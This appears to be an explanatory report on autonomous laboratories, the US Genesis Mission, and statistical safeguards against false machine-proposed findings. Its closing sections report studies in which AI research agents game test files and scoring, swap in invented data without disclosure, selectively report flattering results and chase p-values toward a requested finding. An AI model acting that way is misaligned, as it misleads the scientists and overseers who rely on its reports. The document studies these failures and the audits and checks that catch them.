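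Instruments also drift, so the same sample gives a slightly different reading a week later. Laboratories usually deal with this by repeatedly measuring something known. At Chalmers, 336 of the 976 samples run through the mass spectrometer, about a third, were quality controls. The team also randomised the sample order so that drift would not look like a treatment effect. At Ginkgo, an eighth of each plate held known amounts of the protein. A loop without these controls would run more experiments each day, but it could register a change in the instrument as an improvement in the recipe.

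Some equipment has no software interface, and some has software but no network connection. One such instrument is enough to stop a loop overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button. At Chalmers, people carried files between machines because some instruments were not connected to a network.

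### How failures add up

Suppose an experiment has ten steps, such as weighing, mixing, heating and measuring, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten experiments will fail even though each machine looks reliable.

| Success rate of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
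| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

For 95% of ten-step experiments to finish, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time. Long campaigns need even higher reliability. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and improved a photocatalyst sixfold. If each experiment had ten steps and each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of a day without a fault would be only about 42%.

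Real failures are often correlated. An empty bottle can ruin every sample after it, so a laboratory may run well for a week and then lose a night's work.

If a failed step can be retried once, a step that works 95% of the time fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25% of the time. This raises the chance of finishing all ten steps from 60% to about 97.5%. However, the system has to detect the failure first, and while a robot can retry picking up a vial, it cannot repeat a step that permanently changes the sample, such as baking.

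Unnoticed failures do more harm than stoppages because the loop learns from them. For example, a shifted lamp steered Óptima's search away from promising mixtures. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that flagged failed sample transfers while looking for the best oxidant for a reaction. A separate analysis of the data gave the same ranking of oxidants. The agent could choose measurements within limits that a researcher had approved, but other software validated each request and controlled the instrument. This limited form of level 3 is probably sensible for expensive equipment.

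Robots are still poor at recovering from faults by themselves. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratories" for laboratories meant to keep running and handle their own faults, but calls robust recovery "still immature". Wu and colleagues explain that many robotic arms follow fixed movements and need every object to be in exactly the right place. A slightly shifted rack can therefore stop the whole process.

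The A-Lab relies on people to recover from faults. Sisson reports that a jammed rack, a spill or a lack of ingredients can stop the night's work. A graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* describes the laboratory as running "entirely independent of human supervision", which may be fair for many individual rounds but is misleading about the laboratory as a whole.

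Remote repair can fail too. Wu and colleagues asked six people with little experience to fix staged faults by steering a robotic arm with a 3D mouse. In the simplest test, the arm had stopped partway through moving a vial. Volunteers succeeded in 71% of attempts when one knob controlled every movement, and in 86% when separate buttons controlled some of the rotation. Each design had 14 attempts, so they differed by only two successes. The second design also saved about 26 seconds per repair across all the tests, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it is better.

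Practice seems to matter more. In another test, eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone managed it by the sixth. A laboratory that relies on remote repairs should therefore train people before the first real fault, especially if they will be working while drowsy.

### Which laboratories share their parts

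The 2022 proposal from Argonne was to combine shared FAIR data, reusable models and supercomputing in one system. None of these laboratories clearly has all three.

| System | Shared data | Reusable models | Supercomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Raw data and results in public archives, with standard vocabularies | Public code, but the plans depend on GPT-4o | None described |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Best recipes published | Public validation code, but GPT-5 is closed | No shared research supercomputer described |
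| Argonne agents | No laboratory data | Public code for the agents | A research cluster |
| Golab | No public dataset reported | The builders want other industries to use the system | Not described |

Chalmers comes closest on data, because its database records each hypothesis, plan and result, including the failures, in a form that software can search. In one case, a hypothesis predicted that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, and the software found that an earlier experiment had used that combination as a control. The earlier data showed no such effect, so the team could give the hypothesis a lower priority without running a new experiment. Other laboratories could benefit in the same way if they described their experiments with the same vocabularies.

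The Argonne agents are the easiest to reuse because Vriza and colleagues put their code on GitHub, but the agents have no physical laboratory. The A-Lab has a laboratory and access to the supercomputers at NERSC, which is part of the same national laboratory. But GPT-5 made the choices in its search for lithium conductors, and another group could not preserve that model.

Golab and the Ginkgo campaign come closest to being closed islands. A company can send experiments to Ginkgo's robots, and Golab's builders also want outsiders to use their factory, but using a laboratory doesn't by itself give outsiders the results of its earlier experiments. The Ginkgo paper gives the best recipes in enough detail for others to try them. To train a new model on the campaign, researchers would also need the thousands of recipes that performed badly, with the conditions and faults recorded for each. Some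 plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20 because the laboratory was busy, and without a record of this, a model could attribute the effect of the delay to the recipe.

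## Government programmes building the combined platform

The US government is trying to combine shared data, reusable models, supercomputers and robotic laboratories in one national system. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and all 17 of the department's national laboratories are involved. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the goal as a "unified, closed-loop AI platform". Genesis adds agents and robots to what Argonne's team proposed in 2022.

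### What the order asks for

The official name of the system is the American Science and Security Platform. The executive order behind it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), tells the energy secretary to provide six things as far as practicable:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing for training, simulation and inference
- AI agents and other software to explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows
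- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for each field of science that the platform covers
- secure access to federal, open, proprietary and synthetic datasets
- tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing

This is nearly a complete closed loop. The check on results is the least detailed part, appearing only as a job for the AI agents.

The order also set deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

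| Due | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national challenges | A list of 26 by March |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Indirect: named systems and partners |
| 24 March (120 days) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | Indirect: teams working on data |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories | Indirect: later funding for such laboratories |
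| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | A video shown on 22 July |

The secretary did not have to publish the computing inventory, the data plan or the robotics review, so outsiders can only infer whether the department finished them. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from 27 March, names the supercomputers and 17 initial infrastructure partners, which is reasonable evidence that the department finished the inventory. The evidence for the data plan is weaker, because the slides, dated three days after its deadline, list "data detectives" whose job is to find out what data exist and where.

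The 270-day demonstration matters most, and the department held it a month early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that it was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a gateway where researchers pick an AI model, generate a key and start work without waiting for procurement. Staff had also built a single login for laboratories, universities and companies, which Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge called an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. These advances are useful because separate accounts and rules cause much trouble when an experiment uses several centres. But FedScoop describes only access to tools, and no progress on any of the challenges. The department can fairly say it met the deadline, since the order only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" an initial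 capability. It would have given much stronger evidence with a live run in which the platform chose an experiment, a robot carried it out and the result changed the next choice.

### The pieces

The American Science Cloud is the part researchers will use directly. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) calls it the cornerstone of the platform's infrastructure, hosting and distributing models and data. The department's slides show catalogues of data and models at the top, services for training and simulation beside them, and shared software for running agents underneath. Common interfaces are meant to hide the differences between centres, so a team like the one at the Berkeley beamline would no longer have to write separate adapters for NERSC and Argonne. The Department of Energy promises in *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* to serve "trillions of tokens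 per minute" (a token is a word or part of a word) and to keep hundreds of agents working on long scientific tasks at once.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, builds reusable software for the models. Its teams work on security, data preparation, model evaluation and agent coordination, among other things, and pass their components to the groups working on the national challenges. One team is writing uniform practices for AI-ready data, a term that researchers in the department's laboratories have defined in different ways.

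New supercomputers provide the computing power. Lux, which Oak Ridge developed with the chip company AMD, came online within the first year. The department is building Equinox and Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle, and its timeline also includes Discovery at Oak Ridge and Doudna at NERSC.

Robotics is less central to the published design. None of the cloud's 17 initial partners is primarily a self-driving laboratory, although one is a team from the Department of Energy's large shared instruments. The robots are in separate projects, such as OPAL-OMAHA for biology and a consortium for microelectronics. Another project, MOAT, aims to have AI run particle accelerators. In October the White House announced that the department and the National Science Foundation would invest in autonomous laboratories. The department's website cautiously describes Genesis as "AI for discovery, not automation", which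 seems to conflict with an order that calls for automated workflows and autonomous experiments.

The national challenges determine what the platform is for. Some have numerical targets, such as making power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Another is to digitise eight decades of nuclear research. "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" is much more open-ended, and somebody would have to turn it into narrower questions before a closed loop could work on it.

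The department invited research teams to apply for $293 million to work on these challenges, and received more than 5,000 submissions. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 selected projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest award is $60 million for nuclear energy.

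A second round followed in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger projects ("Super Intelligence" is now the department's term for AI). One will build a digital twin of a fusion device, a simulation that mirrors the real machine. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models.

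### Three kinds of money

Announcements about Genesis mix money from Congress, commitments by federal agencies and contributions in kind from companies.

The department pays for its awards from its own budget. It announced more than $320 million in December 2025, mainly to start building the platform, then allocated about $250 million to research teams in July 2026 and $159 million in October. The July and October allocations total $409 million, well over the $293 million on offer, so either the department found more money or the two totals count different things. Not all of this is new spending on science. The think tank IFP reports that most of the money for the December awards and the call for research teams comes from the department's regular appropriations, including money for work that its Office of Science already funded, or from funds that the laboratories set aside for their own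 research.

Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* explains that they are contributing research awards, funding, datasets and facilities, so the total is not a cash budget for Genesis. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* presents the commitment as part of an effort to redirect federal research spending towards AI and towards individual researchers rather than institutions.

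Companies have promised the Genesis Mission about $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help. FedScoop reporter Lindsey Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The value of these contributions depends on how the companies price their credits and how many researchers use. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, notes that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. A laboratory that builds its loop around a donated model may later have to pay for the model or rebuild the loop.

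### One year on

The Department of Energy's first-anniversary *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges, up from 26, and 20 participating agencies. These figures measure activity rather than discoveries. It is too early to expect many discoveries, because most of the teams won nine-month grants in July. But the order also requires an annual report to the president on "measurable scientific advances", which will be a better test in the second year.

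The programme's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make the datasets that laboratories had already collected AI-ready. The order had allowed 120 days to identify the first data and model assets, including their metadata and provenance, but preparing the data for a model takes much longer.

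Gil also said that funding limited what Genesis could do. For the 2027 budget year, which began in October, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, though this does not cover exactly the same activities as the White House request. Congress had not passed a final bill by late November, and the department was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding that expires on 11 December.

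The dispute over Genesis is more about how to pay for it than whether it should exist. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a House committee supported the programme in June but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure. Gil wants Congress to put Genesis into law so that it can outlast the current administration (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Researchers have little reason to move their data and software onto a shared platform that may close after the next election.

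### Does Genesis take money from other science?

In the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, while making AI and Genesis a primary focus. The office is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. Part of the cut reflects a reorganisation. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that total spending under Gil would rise slightly, to $8.38 billion, with three new offices sharing it.

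Some fields would still lose heavily. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the request would end funding for research on atmospheric systems and cut modelling of the Earth and environment by 76%. Much of what remained would focus on AI and Genesis. Cho quotes an anonymous observer of the department who warned, when it announced the new offices, "We can't abandon the rest of science". In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, similarly argues that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

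In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejects reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. The evidence is mixed. The proposed budget clearly favoured AI over several other fields, but Congress has so far resisted the cuts. The House Appropriations Committee would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion for 2027, $125 million more than in 2026. But when a new programme draws on a nearly level budget, something else must get less, unless the programme is paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway. IFP's account suggests that some other work is getting less and that Genesis is also paying for work that would have gone ahead without it.

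Officials choose the challenges, so a field they leave out may get less help with its data and models, even if it is scientifically promising. The order names six priority areas, from advanced manufacturing to semiconductors, and the department's list leans towards energy and industry. Environmental science appears mainly in topics such as predicting the water available for energy. The list does include basic physics, and it has grown to cover more health and space research as other agencies have joined. The order also requires a review every year.

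### Doubling what, exactly?

The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That means growth of about 7.2% a year, but the order sets no baseline or unit of measurement. A laboratory that went from making 100 samples a year to 200, but still found 10 useful materials a year, would have doubled its productivity measured in samples but not in useful materials. The number of papers could also rise without more useful findings, especially if AI makes papers easier to write.

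The department told FedScoop that it was still recruiting the programme's management team and working out its measures of success. The grants take a more practical approach, because each small team has to measure whether AI gives its research an advantage, and the department uses the result to decide whether the team may compete for a larger award. Those comparisons would be more useful than a national productivity figure if the department published them, including the ones where AI did not help.

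### Open science on a secure platform

Genesis is supposed to share data and models widely while protecting national security. The order requires the department to vet users and enforce export controls. Lawmakers have asked about agents that act without limits and about foreign adversaries copying the models. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the government should also update its oversight of dual-use research, which could help or harm people, because automated laboratories will speed up that research.

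The department's main answer is to build separate open, restricted and classified environments. This is sensible for data, which can be FAIR without being open. It works less well for open-weight models, because the department cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. But restricting a model makes its results harder for outsiders to check. The department asked for outside advice on open-weight models in August (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

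Foreign partners make the balance harder to strike. In June 2026 the department and Japan agreed on a $1 billion partnership to share information, which Axios describes as the international expansion of Genesis. Japan already gives agents access to Fugaku and could build on that, while Europe could build on UNICORE. Golab in Shanghai is a single project, so it avoids many of the problems of connecting 17 laboratories, but it gives other researchers fewer parts to reuse.

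## How many machine-proposed findings are false

Suppose an automated system tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. Its test has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of the false hypotheses pass, and a power of 80%, meaning that 80% of the true ones pass. The system will report 80 true findings and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its findings will be true even if every test works as intended.

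The share of findings that are false depends heavily on what proportion of the hypotheses were true to begin with. If half were true, the same test would give 4,000 true findings and 250 false ones, so 94% of the findings would be true. Nobody knows the proportion in advance, and it varies widely. Experiments supported 12 of the 20 hypotheses that Adam, the yeast robot, derived from a detailed model of metabolism. In the A-Lab's search for lithium conductors, only one of the first 75 samples succeeded. Software that makes hypotheses easier to produce and test will probably lower the proportion, because people can then try unlikely ones.

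### What each remedy costs

| Rule | True findings | False findings | Share true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 80 | 495 | 14% | None |
| 0.1% threshold, same sample size | 31 | 10 | 76% | 49 true findings lost |
| 0.1% threshold, power kept at 80% | 80 | 10 | 89% | About 2.2 times as many measurements |
| 5% threshold, then one replication | 64 | 25 | 72% | 575 more tests, 16 true findings lost |
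| 5% threshold, then two replications | 51 | 1 | 98% | 664 more tests, 29 true findings lost |

The figures for the stricter threshold assume a standard two-sided test, which looks for an effect in either direction. Keeping the power at 80% takes more measurements for all 10,000 hypotheses, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones are true. If each test originally uses ten samples, the stricter threshold requires nearly 120,000 more. One replication requires only 5,750 more, because the system repeats just the 575 tests that passed.

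Replication is therefore usually a better use of resources than one larger test, as long as the two tests are independent. If both rely on the same badly calibrated detector, they can produce the same false finding. When each experiment takes months, one larger test may still be better because the extra samples can run in parallel.

### Why a loop is harder than one batch

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the proposed effect does not exist. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A 5% threshold means accepting any finding with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

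When all the results arrive together, statisticians can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and using the whole list to set the threshold. To report 80 findings from 10,000 tests with a false discovery rate of 5%, the 80th smallest p-value must be no more than 80 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0004.

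A closed loop must act on each result before later results are available, and it may stop at any point. Suppose a loop tests a catalyst that has no effect. It collects data in ten equal batches, runs a significance test at the 5% level on all the data so far after each batch, and stops as soon as a result is significant. It will report an effect about 19% of the time, because each of the ten tests can produce a false positive.

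Reusing data causes a similar problem. An agent that looks at a dataset before deciding what to test can pick a comparison that looks promising, and the same data will then seem to confirm it. If an agent tries six independent comparisons with no real effects and reports the one with the smallest p-value, that value will be below 0.05 about 26% of the time. This can happen unintentionally when the agent chooses each analysis based on the previous result.

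Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report an effect where none exists. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each recorded twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, which participants to include and the details of the statistical model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

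These rates do not apply to every use of an agent, because these agents were asked for a compelling finding, which encouraged them to search. The agents' code did not cause the false findings, since in a related set of runs, programs the agents had written found false effects in only 4.1 to 5.9% of fresh datasets. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not prevent false findings because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

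The researchers' remedy uses the fact that a program, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples and compare how often it picks the same analysis:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

λ = how often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the reported one ÷ how often it picks the analysis overall

If the agent's choice does not depend on the results, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. For GPT-6-Luna, the median λ was about 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. The correction cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but required 640 reruns for each finding. It also missed real effects. The researchers added an effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, and the corrected test, with 240 reruns, detected it 49% of the time. The method also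 assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran.

### Error budgets, held-out data and locked plans

A loop can control its false discovery rate as it goes by treating the permitted error as a budget. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds this into the software that runs an AI scientist, so that the system cannot test a hypothesis without updating the budget. The method, called LORD, sets the threshold for test number t as follows:

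threshold = γₜ × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ⱼ over all earlier discoveries, where j is the number of the test that made each one)

- α is the target false discovery rate.
- W₀ is the part of the budget available at the start.
- γ₁, γ₂ and so on are shrinking shares that add up to no more than 1.

In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005. The first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009, below the threshold of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery. That discovery raises the next threshold to 0.00247; without it, the threshold would have been about 0.00006. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails this one. The thresholds therefore loosen as a loop makes discoveries and tighten when it makes none.

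In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the method had a false discovery rate of about 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed threshold. The target was 5%, which suggests that the method rejected some true findings it could have accepted while still meeting the target.

LORD works only if the p-values are valid, and they are not if the agent has already learned from the test data. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own held-out data. A sandbox removes those files from the part of the computer where the agent's code runs, so the code cannot open them even with the exact path. Information can still leak if the model has seen a public dataset elsewhere, or if the data are normalised before they are split. Sargsyan tested the sandbox separately, and the main program did not yet use it in the version described.

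Testing each hypothesis on separate held-out data also requires a lot of data. If a laboratory divides a million held-out records among 10,000 hypotheses, each gets only 100. A method called the reusable holdout lets many tests share the same data by adding noise to the answers, but the noise makes small effects harder to detect. A robotic laboratory can instead make new samples for each test after the agent has committed to a hypothesis.

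Preregistration makes that commitment checkable. Researchers in medicine and psychology often publish their plan before collecting data, and software can do something similar for every test. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for brain imaging in *CONFIRM*. An agent turns a question into a plan that specifies the outcome, the groups, the expected direction of the effect, the factors to adjust for and the number of tests. Before reading the outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a hash, a checksum that would reveal any later edit.

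Fixed code runs the analysis and applies up to five checks. The checks cover the number of tests, differences between scanners or sites, sample size, whether reasonable alternative analyses agree, and whether the effect appears in a separate group of people. For the number of tests, the code uses the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log, and the brain features it analysed. An agent that declares one test after running 20 must therefore meet the threshold for 20, which under the simplest correction is 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025.

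Wei and colleagues gave CONFIRM 150 deliberately flawed claims. It accepted at most 3% of them, while the comparison systems accepted 23 to 38%. Language models acting as judges endorsed differences between patient groups that could have come from different scanners, even when the evidence they were given described this problem. The comparison somewhat favours CONFIRM, because the flaws mostly matched its checks. Its strictness also meant that it accepted no more than 61% of the claims that the literature supports.

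### E-values

Fixed plans are suitable when the number of tests is known in advance. If the loop instead decides after each test whether to continue, based on the evidence so far, e-values are more suitable. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against it.

Suppose an agent proposes that the gene VAV1 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The null hypothesis is that VAV1 does not regulate it. The e-value therefore averages at most 1 when the agent's proposal is false, and rejecting the null hypothesis supports the proposal.

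A loop can multiply the e-values from successive tests, provided that each averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis whatever the earlier tests showed. It rejects the null hypothesis at level α once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 5%. If the first test gives 4 and the second gives 6, the product is 24 and the loop can stop. If the second test gives 3 instead, the product is 12, and the loop may run a third test without raising the threshold.

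Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each of a series of games, none of which is favourable on average. The chance of ever holding 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20, whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) gives the formal version, known as Ville's inequality. Multiplying p-values gives no such guarantee. Two independent tests with p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true, chance alone gives a product that small about 17% of the time.

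This freedom costs some power. One common formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is:

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

A p-value of 0.016 gives an e-value of about 4, and 0.007 gives about 6. An e-value of 20 from a single test requires a p-value of about 0.0006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A laboratory that plans to run only one test of a hypothesis should therefore use an ordinary p-value.

### Agents that run their own sequence of tests

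*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents run such sequences. Given a hypothesis in plain English, one agent proposes a test of a measurable, expected consequence. The agent sees only the names and descriptions of the available data, so it cannot choose a test because the numbers look good. Another language model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and either stops or proposes another test.

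In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. A search for physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which lowered the total from 1 to 0.5. A test of whether the genes are active in the same tissues gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the total to about 31, above the 10 needed at a level of 10%.

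The team measured error rates by shuffling columns of the data so that the null hypothesis was true, and set the permitted error rate at 10%.

| Test set | Error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (hypotheses from six fields) | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes affecting interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes affecting interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The 10.3% is within run-to-run variation of the limit, so POPPER kept to it. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gave error rates of 17 to 31% on the same tasks. Nine biologists and biostatisticians had error rates and power similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 task but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a real difference in error rates or power.

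The mathematical guarantee depends on the agents choosing relevant tests, running them correctly and interpreting the results correctly. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the error rate on the interleukin-2 task was 78%. Without the relevance check, it was 34% even with the stronger model. Misinterpreted p-values caused 36% of the POPPER failures that the team examined, more than any other cause. *Fisher-R1* (2026) also reports that agents make subtle mistakes on well-defined statistical tests, and no rule for combining p-values can correct the wrong p-values that result.

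It is harder to ensure that each test bears on the main hypothesis. POPPER's guarantee requires that if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is also true. But two genes can be active in the same tissues without one regulating the other, for instance because both are active in the same type of immune cell. Rejecting "these genes are unrelated across tissues" therefore does not refute "ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2". Shuffling the columns removes these indirect associations along with all others, so POPPER's error rate on real data could be higher than the rate in the table.

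POPPER also controls the error for one hypothesis at a time. If it tested the 10,000 hypotheses from the start of this section with 10% error and 60% power, it would report 60 true findings and 990 false ones, so about 6% of its findings would be true. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instead controls the false discovery rate over many findings by applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. To report 80 findings from 10,000 hypotheses at a rate of 5%, a system would need an e-value of at least 10,000 ÷ (0.05 × 80), or 2,500, for each finding. Few hypotheses would reach that value with three to five tests on existing data, which was POPPER's limit. POPPER has so far worked only with static databases, although its design would also allow laboratory experiments (*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, 2026).

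### What audits of AI scientists have found

Statistical safeguards assume that a system reports what it did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this assumption on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that write whole machine-learning papers. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

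One test for leakage used data with some deliberately wrong labels. With 20% of the test labels wrong, a valid score should be no higher than about 80%. Neither system peeked at the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in several runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset. Its papers did not always mention this.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose a flattering metric. The choice often depended on which metric the instructions listed first. They found more evidence of favourable choices when the systems selected datasets. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time when it saw only the datasets' names, and 47% of the time when it also saw the best previous scores.

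The clearest bias was in choosing which result to report. The researchers took five candidate experiments and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A test score is a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to choose the result. The robot that repeated the same dye mixture for a chance at a lucky reading had a similar problem.

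Newer agents still have these problems. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to examine the logs of 300 research runs by six combinations of models and software. The auditors found at least one violation in 299 runs, and an average of about 13 per run. Misreported results and inflated claims of contribution made up 58% of the violations. On tasks from one machine-learning benchmark, agents exploited the test files or gamed the scoring in 88% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the test files accessible and told the agents not to use them for developing a method, so the 88% figure applies to settings where an instruction is the only safeguard.

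The finding that nearly every run contained a violation depends on a broad definition with 14 categories, some of them matters of judgement. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families checked 40 runs for four kinds of cheating and flagged none of the runs. The same auditors caught every known case of gaming in a separate test. Outright cheating may therefore be uncommon in some settings where exaggerated reporting is routine. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents reported real results selectively rather than inventing them, but notes that nobody has measured how common either problem is.

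### Reviewing the paper or the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI reviewer could detect the flaws. For each type of flaw, they gave it 200 projects, half of them flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
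| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did no better than chance, because a paper that reports one good experiment looks the same whether the system ran one or fifty. With the logs, the reviewer did much better but still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers were flawed, it would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones. An audit like this can be used to select papers for a person to examine, but it should not be the sole basis for rejecting them.

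Human reviewers face the same difficulty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed the same data after receiving a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They tended to reach the conclusion that matched the belief. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 analyses, and at least two of three reviewers passed 31 of them. Most of the reviewers were probably right, since each analysis was defensible by itself.

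The selection was visible only in the logs. Each agent had fitted 100 models over ten rounds. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, then drifted apart as they chose what to try next, and finally picked a result that suited the belief even better. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an "m-value":

m = 2 × the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as far out in the same direction as the reported one

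If 1% of the analyses give a result that extreme, m is 0.02. The team estimates the share by having many agents analyse the same data, and doing this for the immigration question cost about $100. A low m-value is a reason to ask how someone chose the analysis, but it doesn't prove the analysis wrong. If most analysts overlook an important adjustment, an analyst who makes it will look like an outlier.

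Auditors that check complete logs have since improved. Siow and colleagues compared their auditor with 17 human experts on 60 runs. About 87% of the violations it reported matched the experts' findings, and it found 83% of the violations the experts had identified. A version that monitored the agents as they worked, and sent them back to fix problems, cut the average number of remaining violations per run from 14.9 to 9.4.

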